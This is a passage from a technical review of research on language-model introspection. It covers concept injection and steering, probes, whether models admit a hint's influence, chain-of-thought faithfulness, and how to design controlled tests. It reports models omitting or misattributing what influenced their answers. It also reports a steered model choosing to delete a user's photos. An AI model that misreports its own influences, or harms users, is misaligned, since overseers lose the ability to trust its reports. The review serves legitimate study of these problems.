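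At this strength, the steered models often stopped answering the question and instead wrote text expressing the injected emotion. Between 65% and 100% of their reports under the pain vector contained no usable option, so another language model had to label them. At the lower strength, where the models still mostly answered properly, none named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports.

### States that left a trace

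The steered models did name some injected emotions when asked about themselves. Sadness and fear were tested in five configurations at two strengths, giving 20 comparisons. In six of them, the model named the injected emotion significantly more often when asked about itself than when asked about the neutral passage. For fear in Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 37.2% and 7.5%, and for sadness in Qwen2.5-32B, 43.9% and 28.3%. In two other comparisons, the difference went the other way. These results are consistent with self-reports that carry some information about the model's own state, but they could also arise if the vector affects answers about feelings more than answers about tone.

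Ferrara also injected joy, anger, calm and three ordinary topics in the two smaller models, with the vector off during the question. In Qwen, restoring the state for joy, calm, the ocean or music raised the probability of the matching option more than that of the other options in many trials, but rarely changed the answer. The result for anger depended on the measure. At the highest strength, the log-odds of choosing anger over its alternatives rose above the sham level in 97% of trials with the state and 68% with the text alone. But the model chose anger over fear less often with the state (48% of trials) than without it (59%).

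Of the 441 comparisons in this extension, 22 favoured the state report by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero. If there were no effects and the intervals were accurate, about 11 would do so by chance. So some of the traces are probably real, but relying on any particular one would be unwise. None of the 22 was for pain, and the only one for sadness changed no choices.

### When a probe can read a state that the model doesn't report

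A null result would be unsurprising if the injected state had faded before the model answered. Both of Ferrara's studies tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the condition from the activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the probe distinguished intervention from sham on 46 of 48 new cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 36 of 48 in Mistral-7B, and made no errors when applied to later layers. In the pain study, a probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy from the text alone was 58% to 77%.

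The pain study's result is more informative than the first study's. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a change tends to persist at the positions where the experimenter made it, whether or not any later layer uses it. The first study's probe averaged over the prompt, which included those positions. In the pain study, Ferrara had not altered the position that the probe read, so any information about the state had to come from other positions. In Llama, the probe's accuracy there rose from the level achievable from the text alone to over 99% at the first layer that could receive this information. The model had therefore moved some information about the state to the position where it formed its answer.

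Even so, the probe's success doesn't show that the model used the trace. The probe learns from labelled examples which combination of activations separates pain from sadness, but the layers that produce words may not respond to that combination. Ferrara added the pain vector only at the last token before an answer, after each of seven layers. Out of 60 trials per setting, pain was the top answer in at most 5 for Llama and 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, no more than expected by chance with 11 options. This doesn't prove that the state can't affect the model's words, because adding a vector at one token doesn't recreate the state that builds up while a model reads and writes under its influence.

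A trained known positive is a model trained to make the report in question, and testing it shows whether the experiment would register such a report. In the first study, Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random vectors and tested it on 100 new ones. The model answered correctly on all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials. The resulting d' of 5.15 is the highest value that the log-linear correction allows with 100 trials of each kind, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the model really was.

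In the pain study, the trained models named pain, sadness and fear correctly on all 40 new tasks. Ferrara kept the text the same in all conditions, so the models could have learned this only from the activations. Without the training, the same models never named any of the three.

These models prove that the information was present in a form that a language model can learn to report, but training may have created the ability to report it rather than revealed one the model already had. A test with emotions left out of training supports the idea that training created it. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report six states, including pain but not sadness, and then injected sadness. With "sadness" among the options, the model answered "pain" every time. Llama did so in 80% of trials. Training had apparently tied the word "pain" to a region of activations that includes sadness, and only a test with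 a similar state left out of training could reveal this.

The pain vector changes how the untrained models behave, which is a reason not to dismiss it as an inert trace. In a task from the original pain research, a model had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector, 29% with sadness, 23% with a random vector of the same length and 3% with fear, and never without a vector. When Ferrara replaced the lamp with a switch that did nothing, pain and sadness had the same effect, at 56% each. In at least some settings, then, pain affects the model's choices differently from sadness, its nearest foil, although the model's reports don't distinguish the two.

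Ferrara asked for reports after a related version of the task, in which one button promised relief. With the pain vector restored, the same model never named pain in 1,212 reports, including 373 that followed a harmful choice. After harmful choices, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B named pain in 15% of trials with the text alone and 6% with the vector restored. The self-reports therefore did not reveal a change that had altered what the model did.

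This still leaves open whether the untrained models lack a route from the state to their words or have one that something blocks. Ferrara suggests measuring how the injected state changes the activations where the report begins, then copying that change into an unsteered model. If a trained reporter named pain after receiving the same change and an untrained model didn't, the two models would have to differ in what they do with the information from that point on.

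## Do the controls work for influences and states that nobody injected?

When a user's suggestion changes a model's answer, or a model's activations shift over a long conversation, no experimenter has set the state that the model should report. To check the self-report, researchers have to find out what happened in another way, such as by running the model again without the suggestion.

### Asking again without the hint

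If a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney", a model that answers "Sydney" may have copied the user or made the same mistake independently. A researcher can test which is more likely by deleting the suggestion and asking again.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, applied this removal test to hints, which are any text in the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion, a search result or another AI's answer. They recorded the model's answer with the hint, then ran the same question four times without it. They counted the hint as influential if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't give the hinted answer with the hint, or if it also gave that answer in at least three of the runs without it. They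 dropped the remaining cases.

Nisbett and Bellows had to compare different readers of a job applicant's file, but a language model starts each run afresh, so researchers can test the influence on a single answer. However, a model can answer the same question differently from run to run. Suppose a hint has no effect, and the model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time anyway. On about 19% of such questions, it would give that answer in the run with the hint and in at most one of the other four runs, and the test would wrongly count the hint as influential. Few questions seem to be this uncertain, though. In a set of 500 questions, Qwen3-8B was evenly split between right and wrong answers on only 30.

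The removal test also detects only changes in the answer. If a model already believed that the capital was Sydney and the suggestion made it more confident, the test counts the suggestion as having no influence. If the model then says it relied on the suggestion, the test marks that report wrong, even though the suggestion may have affected the model's processing.

### Why counting admissions isn't enough

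Comparing the removal test with the model's report gives four cases.

| | Model says it relied on the hint | Model doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer | correct admission | omission |
| Hint made no difference | false attribution | correct denial |

Many studies have looked only at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers add a hint, select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. A model that mentioned every hint it saw, whether or not the hint affected its answer, would score 100%, but those mentions wouldn't help a user tell whether the model had copied the answer or reached it independently.

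Zhou and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of influential hints admitted + share of non-influential hints denied)

A model that always admits reliance scores ½ (100% + 0%), or 0.50, as does one that never admits it or one that answers at random. For yes/no reports, this score equals the AUROC.

Eleven leading models answered 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a user's suggestion that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Models were instructed to end each answer with a line starting "RELIED ON", followed by any information the answer depended on, or "none". The table shows four of the models, with d' calculated from the rounded rates.

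| Model | Admitted reliance when the hint mattered | Admitted reliance when it didn't | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.8 |

GPT-5 mini would rank first of the eleven models on admissions alone, but it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. The nine models other than GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 admitted only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions.

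Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of these models attributes its answers faithfully, and a user who relies on the final line would agree. But balanced accuracy depends both on how well a model tells the cases apart and on how willing it is to admit reliance. GPT-5.5 has a higher balanced accuracy than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, yet all three have a similar d'. With a neutral criterion, a d' of 0.9 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 may therefore be about as good as GPT-5.5 at telling the cases apart, but much more reluctant to mention the user. The d' estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3, because only 126 suggestions changed its answers.

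Some of this sensitivity may come from simply checking whether the answer matches the user's suggestion. When the two differ, a model can safely write "none", and so could anyone who compared them. A rule that attributes the answer to the user whenever the two match needs no access to the model, yet it scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the open models that Zhou and colleagues trained. They therefore also scored the models on only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this rule is at chance. On those answers, the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

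### Training a model to say when it relied on a hint

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether training a model to acknowledge hints in its reasoning would also make its final answers more open about them. They took Qwen3-8B's own responses and, where a hint had influenced the response, added a sentence to the reasoning that said so. Then they trained the model on the edited responses.

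The trained model acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions and 32% of non-influential ones in its reasoning, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final line never credited the user, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Leaving the final line out of the training made almost no difference, with balanced accuracies of 0.73 for the reasoning and 0.50 for the final line.

Again, the constant answer left out information, since the reasoning in the same responses often distinguished influential suggestions from the others. Zhou and colleagues also cite Young, who found that reasoning models acknowledge misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

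They then trained the final line directly, with a method they call CREDIT. They again started from the model's own responses, keeping the reasoning and answer and replacing only the last line. The new line named the hint if the removal test had found it influential and read "none" if not. The labels came from the model's own answers without the hint, so no human had to judge what had influenced the model.

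This training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The trained model missed 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14% of non-influential ones. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the last lines among the training examples, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50, so practice in writing such a line can't explain the gain. The training made the model more likely to report a suggestion's influence but no less likely to follow suggestions, and the accuracy of its answers hardly changed.

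Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so the trained model had learned to do more than compare its answer with the user's. Its remaining mistakes suggest that it still partly confused agreement with influence. In 48 of 50 sampled false attributions, the model credited a hint for an answer it would have given anyway.

The model may have learned to judge how hard a question is. If it rarely knows the answers to obscure questions, it could credit the user whenever a question looks obscure, without any record of what happened while it was answering. Zhou and colleagues found that CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. But a second model trained on the same questions, answers and labels might do just as well. Zhou and colleagues don't claim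 that their models introspect, and say that evidence of introspection would require an influence that nobody could predict from the hint.

### Several hints, and a hint that nobody gave

A model that has learned to report one kind of hint may not recognise another. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. In one set of questions, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a search result had changed its answer. It seems to have learned to name either the user or no influence at all. Similarly, Ferrara's trained models called sadness "pain" when their training had included pain but not sadness.

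Training on suggestions, passages, search results and other AIs' answers together worked better. It also raised balanced accuracy for two kinds of hint that were not in the training: a tag marking an answer as verified (0.51 to 0.75) and a user who claims to be a professor (0.68 to 0.79). The gains shrank when the researchers reworded these hints. Balanced accuracy barely rose (0.62 to 0.63) for answers hidden in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

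The test closest to a mismatched-cue control put two conflicting hints in one prompt, such as a user's suggestion and a search result. The model had to name the hint that had influenced its answer, so detecting some influence wasn't enough. Training on single hints raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on this task from 0.64 to 0.75, while training on suggestions alone lowered it to 0.57. When another AI's answer was the influential hint, both Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time, even after the broader training.

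Every hint that Zhou and colleagues scored was in the prompt. An experimenter could also ask about a hint that nobody gave, for example by showing the model a search result and then asking whether the user's suggestion affected its answer. This would test whether the question itself leads the model to report an influence. Suppose a model says it relied on 40% of the visible hints that made no difference to its answers. If it also says it relied on 40% of absent hints, it probably accepts whatever influence it is asked about. If it says so for only 2% of absent hints, the false attributions depend on seeing the hint.

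When a model denies being influenced by a hint that wasn't in its prompt, this is weak evidence that it knows what influenced it, because it can reread the prompt and see that the hint is absent. Asking about the wrong concept is a harder test when a concept was injected, because the prompt doesn't show which one it was. For hints in a prompt, a harder test is to include a hint that doesn't change the model's answer and ask whether it did.

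### Does silence about a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful just because it omits a hint that influenced the answer. A model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any short account of it has to leave something out and can be incomplete without being false.

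Researchers gave three small open models three kinds of hints: an opinion from a Stanford professor, a tag in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking one of the options. By the usual test, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful in every setting. The researchers then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed.

In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. In the other test, they trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning they could test contained a step that changed this answer when forgotten.

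These results show that the written reasoning often affects the answer, but not that it states why the model gave that answer. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to list arguments for option B, and those arguments lead it to answer B. If replacing the arguments with dots changed the answer, the reasoning would pass the test even though it never mentioned the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

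Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. For the professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b with 16 responses, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For the metadata and the black squares, more attempts hardly helped.

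They take the rise as a sign that the silent responses were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if a model mentions the hint even occasionally, the measure has to rise as more responses are sampled. If every response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would give an 89% chance of at least one mention. A user who reads a single response would still usually learn nothing about the hint. The measure also counts mentions only when the hint influenced the answer, so a model that sometimes mentions any hint it sees, influential or not, would score just as well.

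The difference between the hints is more informative. These models sometimes acknowledge a hint that gives a person's opinion, but they hardly ever acknowledge a tag or a black square, however many attempts they make. A low rate of admission for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's silence about a hint doesn't prove that its written reasoning is false or useless. Whether the report tracks the hint's influence is a narrower question. If the model leaves out the hint just as often when the hint changed its answer as when it didn't, we can't tell from the omission whether the hint had an effect, even if the model really used every step it wrote down.

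### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

Some states don't come from a hint that a researcher can remove. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) studied four states that might change during an ordinary conversation: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). A "state" here is a direction in the model's activations, and Martorell makes no claim about feelings.

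Martorell found each direction by having the model answer neutral questions under two opposing instructions, such as to be sad or to be happy, and taking the difference between the average activations. The direction serves as a probe that scores how far the activations lie towards either end. Ferrara used linear probes in the same way for injected states, but here there is no injection to check the scores against.

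In the first version of the study, Llama-3.2-3B held 40 conversations of ten turns each with another model playing the user. After each turn, Martorell asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation to rate one state from 0 to 9. The model gave almost the same number every time, using only one to four different values on average. Martorell therefore averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

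rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

A model that always writes "7" can still have a rating that moves from 6.8 to 7.2 as the probabilities shift.

Martorell compared these ratings with the probe's score for the model's last reply before the question. The rank correlations were 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. In Llama-3.1-8B, they reached 0.96 for interest and 0.93 for wellbeing, but the correlation for focus was −0.23. Adding a state's direction to the 3B model's activations also moved the rating the expected way. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports could be a practical way to monitor such states.

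### What changed in the current version

The current version, which Martorell wrote with Bianchi, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It covers eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and 100 conversation topics. In each conversation, the researchers read the probe before the question and again just before the model gave its rating. The table gives averages over the eight models. A link of 0.11 means that when the probe's score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.11 standard deviations higher, after allowing for the general trend over the conversation.

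| State | Link with probe before the question | Link with probe after the question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Before the question, the ratings were almost unrelated to three of the four states. Over the ten turns, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings of interest and focus also rose while their probes fell. In the first version, the probes for interest and focus had risen along with the ratings.

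Allowing for the trend can't explain why the original result disappeared. When Martorell and Bianchi left the trend in, only 7 of the 32 combinations of model and state had a significantly positive link, and 11 had a significantly negative one. The first version had also found positive correlations within single turns, where a trend over time can't produce them. The two versions differ in several other ways, including the conversations and the layers at which the researchers read some of the probes, so the cause of the reversal isn't clear. The newer result deserves more weight because it comes from more models and conversations.

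Bad probes probably don't explain the weak links either. When the researchers steered models along each probe's direction, an outside model usually correctly identified which of two replies sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 97% across the models and states, compared with 50% by chance.

### How the question moves the state

In the first version, Martorell and Bianchi read the probe before the question to keep the question from affecting the score. They also read it afterwards to measure that effect, comparing the score just before a rating with the score just before the model's next ordinary reply. As a control, they asked the model to rate length, which has nothing to do with feelings. The table gives the shifts in units of the standard deviation of the score before ordinary replies.

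| State | Shift when asked about the state | Shift when asked about length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 |

These shifts are far larger than the changes over a whole conversation, and they are nearly the same for both questions, so the drop in measured wellbeing is not specific to asking about happiness. The activations may shift because the model is about to write a single digit instead of a helpful paragraph, and the probes may partly respond to that difference. If so, the label "wellbeing" describes the probe less accurately at that point than during an ordinary reply.

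The rating question also removed much of the variation that a rating would need to track. This does more harm than a constant shift, which researchers could subtract. Scores taken after the question typically varied only a fifth as much as scores taken before an ordinary reply. The wellbeing score at the start of one reply correlated at 0.58 with the score at the start of the next, but at only 0.17 with the score taken after the rating question.

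Asking people to report an emotion can also change their physical response to it, as Kassam and Mendes found in a 2013 study cited by Martorell and Bianchi. In the language models, the question changes the state so much that a rating may describe the state during the question and still reveal very little about the conversation before it.

Even the links between ratings and probes after the question don't show that each rating follows its own state. If a model gave higher numbers whenever its activations were generally more positive, its happiness rating would still be linked to the happiness probe. The first version compared the real probes with random directions, which can't rule this out because a random direction has little to do with positivity. The mismatched comparison uses the probes for the other states to check, for example, whether the happiness rating follows the happiness probe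 more closely than the interest probe.

Martorell and Bianchi added this comparison in the current version, testing each rating's own probe against the strongest of the other three. The strongest of three probes is more likely to score well by chance, so they compared the difference with what they got after shuffling the data. The probes are distinct enough for this test to make sense. In 23 of the 32 combinations, a probe's score at the start of a reply matched its own score over the rest of the reply better than it matched any other probe's. But before the question, the links for interest, focus and impulsivity are so weak that the comparison has little to separate.

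Steering still moved the ratings in the current version, by about two points for wellbeing and one point for each of the other states. So the ratings depend on these directions when an experimenter pushes the activations far enough. The much smaller differences that arise in conversation mostly disappear once the question is asked.

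## How should a mismatched-cue test for a language model be built?

A comment under the forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* proposed an early version of this test. The experimenter tells the model that some trials contain injected thoughts about one concept, injects a different concept, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. The commenter expected this to make a model that was making up its answer more likely to say "no". But a "no" alone could mean either that the model recognised the mismatch or that it denies every injection. To distinguish these, the experimenter needs two concepts, each sometimes injected and sometimes named in the question.

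### Measuring the effect of a match

Suppose an experimenter injects concept X or Y while a model reads a short passage, then asks about one of the two. Write L(q, a) for the log-odds of "yes" when the question names q and the experimenter applied a. (The earlier formulas put the applied cue first, but the order doesn't change the result.) The effect of a match is

G = ½ [L(X, X) + L(Y, Y) − L(X, Y) − L(Y, X)]

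The derivation that follows, including the case in which G fails, is this reference's own. Suppose that the log-odds are the sum of up to three parts:

- b(q) is the question's baseline, the log-odds of "yes" to question q without an injection.
- v(a) is the amount by which injecting a pushes every answer towards "yes".
- m is the extra push when the injected concept is the one in the question.

The two matching cells then add up to b(X) + b(Y) + v(X) + v(Y) + 2m, and the two mismatched cells add up to the same sum without the 2m. The difference is 2m, so G = m.

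A test that asks only about X doesn't have this protection, because

L(X, X) − L(X, Y) = m + v(X) − v(Y)

If X raises every answer by 3 and Y raises every answer by 1, this gap is 2 even when m is zero. The same comparison for the question about Y gives −2, so G, the average of the two, is 0.

### When the biases don't cancel

*Introspection or entropy* suggests that injections often shrink a model's log-odds instead of adding a fixed amount to them. Let k(a) be the fraction of the baseline that remains after injecting a. If k is 1, the injection changes nothing, and if k is 0, "yes" and "no" become equally likely. The log-odds are now k(a) · b(q), plus m for matches, which gives

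G = m + ½ [k(X) − k(Y)] [b(X) − b(Y)]

The second term is an error. Suppose the model has no information about the match, so m = 0. The questions about X and Y have baselines of −6 and −2, respectively. Injecting X leaves half of the baseline, and injecting Y leaves 80% of it.

| | X injected (k = 0.5) | Y injected (k = 0.8) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question about X (b = −6) | −3.0 | −4.8 |
| Question about Y (b = −2) | −1.0 | −1.6 |

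G is ½ (−3.0 − 1.6 + 4.8 + 1.0), or 0.6. A match seems to multiply the odds of "yes" by 1.8, although it has no effect. If the two values of k were swapped, G would be −0.6, which could hide a real effect of the same size.

The error is the same if an injection pulls answers towards some value t other than zero. The log-odds are then k(a) · b(q) + [1 − k(a)] · t. The extra term depends only on which concept the experimenter injected, so it cancels just as v(a) does.

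Testing many pairs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the experimenter draws both concepts at random, the expected error is the covariance of k and b, which is positive when concepts with a high k also tend to have a high b. For example, an unusual concept may seem an unlikely choice for a researcher, which lowers b, and its vector may also disrupt the model more, which lowers k. If k had a standard deviation of 0.15, b had a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them was 0.5, G would be too high by 0.15 on average, however many pairs the experimenter tested. If k and b were independent, the errors would average out to zero, but they would still add a scatter of about 0.3 to the individual pairs.

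### Choosing the foils

Because the error is a product, it disappears if the two concepts have the same baseline or the same impact. Matching on both is safer, since no match is perfect. If the baselines differ by at most 0.5 and the values of k by at most 0.05, the error can't exceed 0.0125.

Sham trials give the baselines directly. To estimate k, the experimenter can inject a concept and ask perhaps 20 unrelated questions, with baselines that range from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". Plotting the log-odds with the injection against the log-odds without it should give roughly a straight line with slope k. Unrelated questions may not respond the same way as questions about injected thoughts, so it also helps to compare how much the two vectors disturb the model's output in general. In the pain study, Ferrara rescaled random vectors until their average effect on the next-token probabilities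 was within 3% of the pain vector's. The same method works for foils, but lengthening a vector also makes it a stronger cue, so it is better to start with two concepts of similar impact and rescale them only slightly.

The foil also has to differ enough from the other concept. By the simple formula for the mismatch gap, G, a cosine of 0.5 between their vectors halves the gap, so the experimenter needs four times as many pairs to measure it equally well. It makes sense to start with distant foils, whose cosine is near zero, and then try near ones.

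There should be enough foils to choose from. The 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had an average pairwise cosine of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the cosines follow a bell curve, each concept has about 140 possible foils with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, and about 24 with a cosine above 0.5.

### A procedure

1. Collect several hundred concepts and build a vector for each. Set aside about 100 of them for choosing the layer, the injection strength and the wording.
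2. For the remaining concepts, measure the baseline of each question with sham trials and the impact of each vector with unrelated questions.
3. Pair concepts that have similar baselines and impacts and a cosine near zero. Use each concept in only one pair.
4. For each pair, give the model a neutral passage and a prewritten reply. While the model processes them, inject X, Y, a random vector with the same impact, or nothing.
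5. Remove the vector. Tell the model how often injections happen, and that an injected thought may be about something other than the concept in the question. Ask about X and, in a separate run, about Y.
6. Read the log-odds of "yes" at the first token of the answer, adding up the different spellings of each answer. Calculate G for the pair.
7. Repeat the test with a reversed question, with a question about the author of the passage, and with a forced choice between X and Y.
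8. Repeat it with near foils, and run it on a copy of the model that has learned to report injections.

The final test must not reuse the concepts from step 1, because the setting that scores best among many does so partly by luck. *Did I See It or Think It?* used 50 concepts to choose the injection layer and strength for Gemma-3-27B. The model detected and correctly named the injected concept, without also claiming to see it in the image, on 38% of trials with those concepts and 33% of trials with 100 new ones.

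The same study expressed injection strength as a fraction of the length of the activation to which the vector is added. This makes layers easier to compare, since the raw concept vectors were about 20 times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21. Injections at 10% strength usually went undetected, 20% worked best, and 40% or more could stop the model from answering in the required format. Stronger injections are therefore not always a better test. Ferrara considers the lower of two strengths in the pain study more informative because the models still answered the question at that strength.

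The final test should also use several wordings of the prompt, and the experimenter should report the results for all of them. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a document about how introspection might work, its detection accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. An experimenter who tried only the version with the document would have ranked Qwen above Llama, the reverse of their order without it.

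Reading the first token avoids using another program to interpret longer answers, a step that can introduce errors. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) describes an automatic scorer that marked 53% of one model's correct answers to trivia questions as wrong, and 26% of another's. It often rejected a right answer that appeared inside a longer sentence, and the models differed in how much they wrote. An earlier version of the study had found that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. After Cacioli corrected the scores, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

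The log-odds can mislead if the model was unlikely to answer "yes" or "no". If the two answers together have a probability of only 1%, their ratio describes an answer the model would almost never give. The experimenter should therefore report their combined probability in every condition.

### What sham trials and early removal add

G doesn't use the sham trials, so it can't show whether the model detects injections. To test that, the experimenter needs to compare mismatched trials with shams. An injection should raise the log-odds of "yes" more on the question about injected thoughts than on unrelated questions with the same baseline. If a random vector with the same impact raises the log-odds just as much, the model has probably detected a disturbance rather than a concept.

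There are two reasons to remove the vector before asking the question. The better-known one is concept leakage. The other is that an active vector may change how the model reads the question, which Ferrara calls probe-encoding perturbation in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. With "oceans" still active, a model might understand "Was the thought about masquerades?" slightly differently than it would on a sham trial, and would then be answering a different question.

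Removing the vector early makes the test harder, because the model can rely only on what remains in its stored results. A model that could report a state only while it lasted would fail. A second version that leaves the vector on can check for this, but a positive result from that version is weaker evidence.

The reply in step 4 is prewritten, so the text is identical in every condition. An observer who sees only the text can only perform at chance, and any difference between conditions must come from the activations. If the model writes its own reply under the vector's influence, the experimenter has to show that reply to an observer and ask the observer the same question.

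### Three ways to get a match without a report

Even with perfectly matched foils, a positive G doesn't prove that the model is reporting an injected thought. If the model's activations already lean towards oceans, it may say "yes" to a question that mentions oceans just because the word seems to fit.

Reversing the question tests this. The experimenter asks, "Was this trial free of an injected thought about oceans?", to which the right answer on a matching trial is "no". Suppose that a match contributes a genuine report, d, and a general pull towards "yes", y. Then

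G for the direct question = y + d

G for the reversed question = y − d

Half the difference between the two values of G is d, the contribution of the report, and half their sum is y, the pull towards "yes". If G is 0.8 for the direct question and 0.6 for the reversed one, d is only 0.1 and y is 0.7. The model has to understand the reversed question for this to work. To check that, researchers can state in the prompt which thought they injected and see whether the model answers both versions correctly.

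A reversed question can't rule out that the vector changes the model's judgement of whatever it is asked about. The experimenter can test this by keeping the injection the same and asking, "Was the author of this passage thinking about oceans?" If G is as large for this question as for the question about the model, the vector makes oceans seem present in general, and the model may not have monitored anything about itself. Subtracting the G for the passage question from the G for the model question leaves the part specific to the model. The comparison is fair only if the two prompts are as alike as possible and have similar baselines, since Lederman and Mahowald found that answers in this kind of test depend heavily on the prompt.

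*Did I See It or Think It?* used a similar control for open-ended answers. Under the same injection, Gemma-3-27B gave the concept as the first word that came to mind on 3.3% of trials, but named it as an injected thought on 31.3%. The vector's general tendency to bring up its concept therefore explains little of the 31.3%. However, asking the model to look for a thought may make it more likely to use whatever concept is active, so this control doesn't replace the question about the author.

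The third possibility is that the model just matches a word in the question to a trace of the injection. It would then also favour the injected concept if the experimenter asked it to pick X or Y without mentioning injections.

### What forced choice fixes and what it leaves

A forced choice between X and Y prevents the model from denying both. Suppose C(a) is the log-odds of choosing X over Y after injecting a. If the same three parts determine the choice, C(X) is b(X) − b(Y) + m and C(Y) is b(X) − b(Y) − m. The general push v(a) cancels in each case because it favours both options equally, and m is half of C(X) − C(Y).

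Forced choice doesn't remove the error from shrinking log-odds. With k(a) included, half the difference is

m + ½ [k(X) − k(Y)] [b(X) − b(Y)]

which is the same as before. Subtracting the model's preference on sham trials doesn't help either. If the model normally prefers Y by 4 and an injection of X halves all preferences, X gains 2 relative to the sham trial even though the model has learned nothing about the injection. Forced choice therefore needs the same matched foils as the yes/no question.

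Each pair should appear in both orders, because models favour certain positions and numbers. With more than two options, the experimenter should shuffle the list, but this also makes the task harder. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* injected a vector at one of ten labelled words and asked the model for that word's label, or "none" if nothing had been injected. Llama-3.1-8B named the right label on 72% of injection trials when the digits 0 to 9 were in order and on 36% when they were shuffled. On trials without an injection, its rate of correctly answering "none" fell from 70% to 13%. Both scores for naming the label are far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the drop suggests that some errors come from looking up the label rather than from failing to find the injection.

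### How many concepts, and how sure

The unit of analysis should be the concept. Asking about "oceans" at seven layers and five strengths gives 35 measurements, but they all depend on the same vector and the same word. Fifty concepts would give 1,750 measurements. If those for each concept rose and fell together, there would be only 50 independent results, and a confidence interval that treated all 1,750 as independent would be almost six times too narrow.

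A bootstrap can account for this by keeping all measurements for a pair together. The experimenter draws pairs at random from the tested pairs, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and calculates the average G. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of averages, and the middle 95% is the interval. If a concept appears in several pairs, the experimenter has to draw concepts instead, because pairs that share a concept aren't independent.

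When the measurement is the log-odds, more precision has to come from new concepts and passages, because running the same prompt again gives the same value apart from small computational differences.

If G is near zero, the experimenter needs an equivalence test to show that any effect is small. Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses the largest effect that would be unimportant. A margin of 0.2 is one reasonable choice, because a change of 0.2 in the log-odds moves the probability of "yes" by at most five percentage points, wherever the model starts. The result passes at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the average G lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. For a 90% chance of passing when there is really no effect, the test needs about

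number of pairs = 10.8 × (standard deviation of G ÷ margin)²

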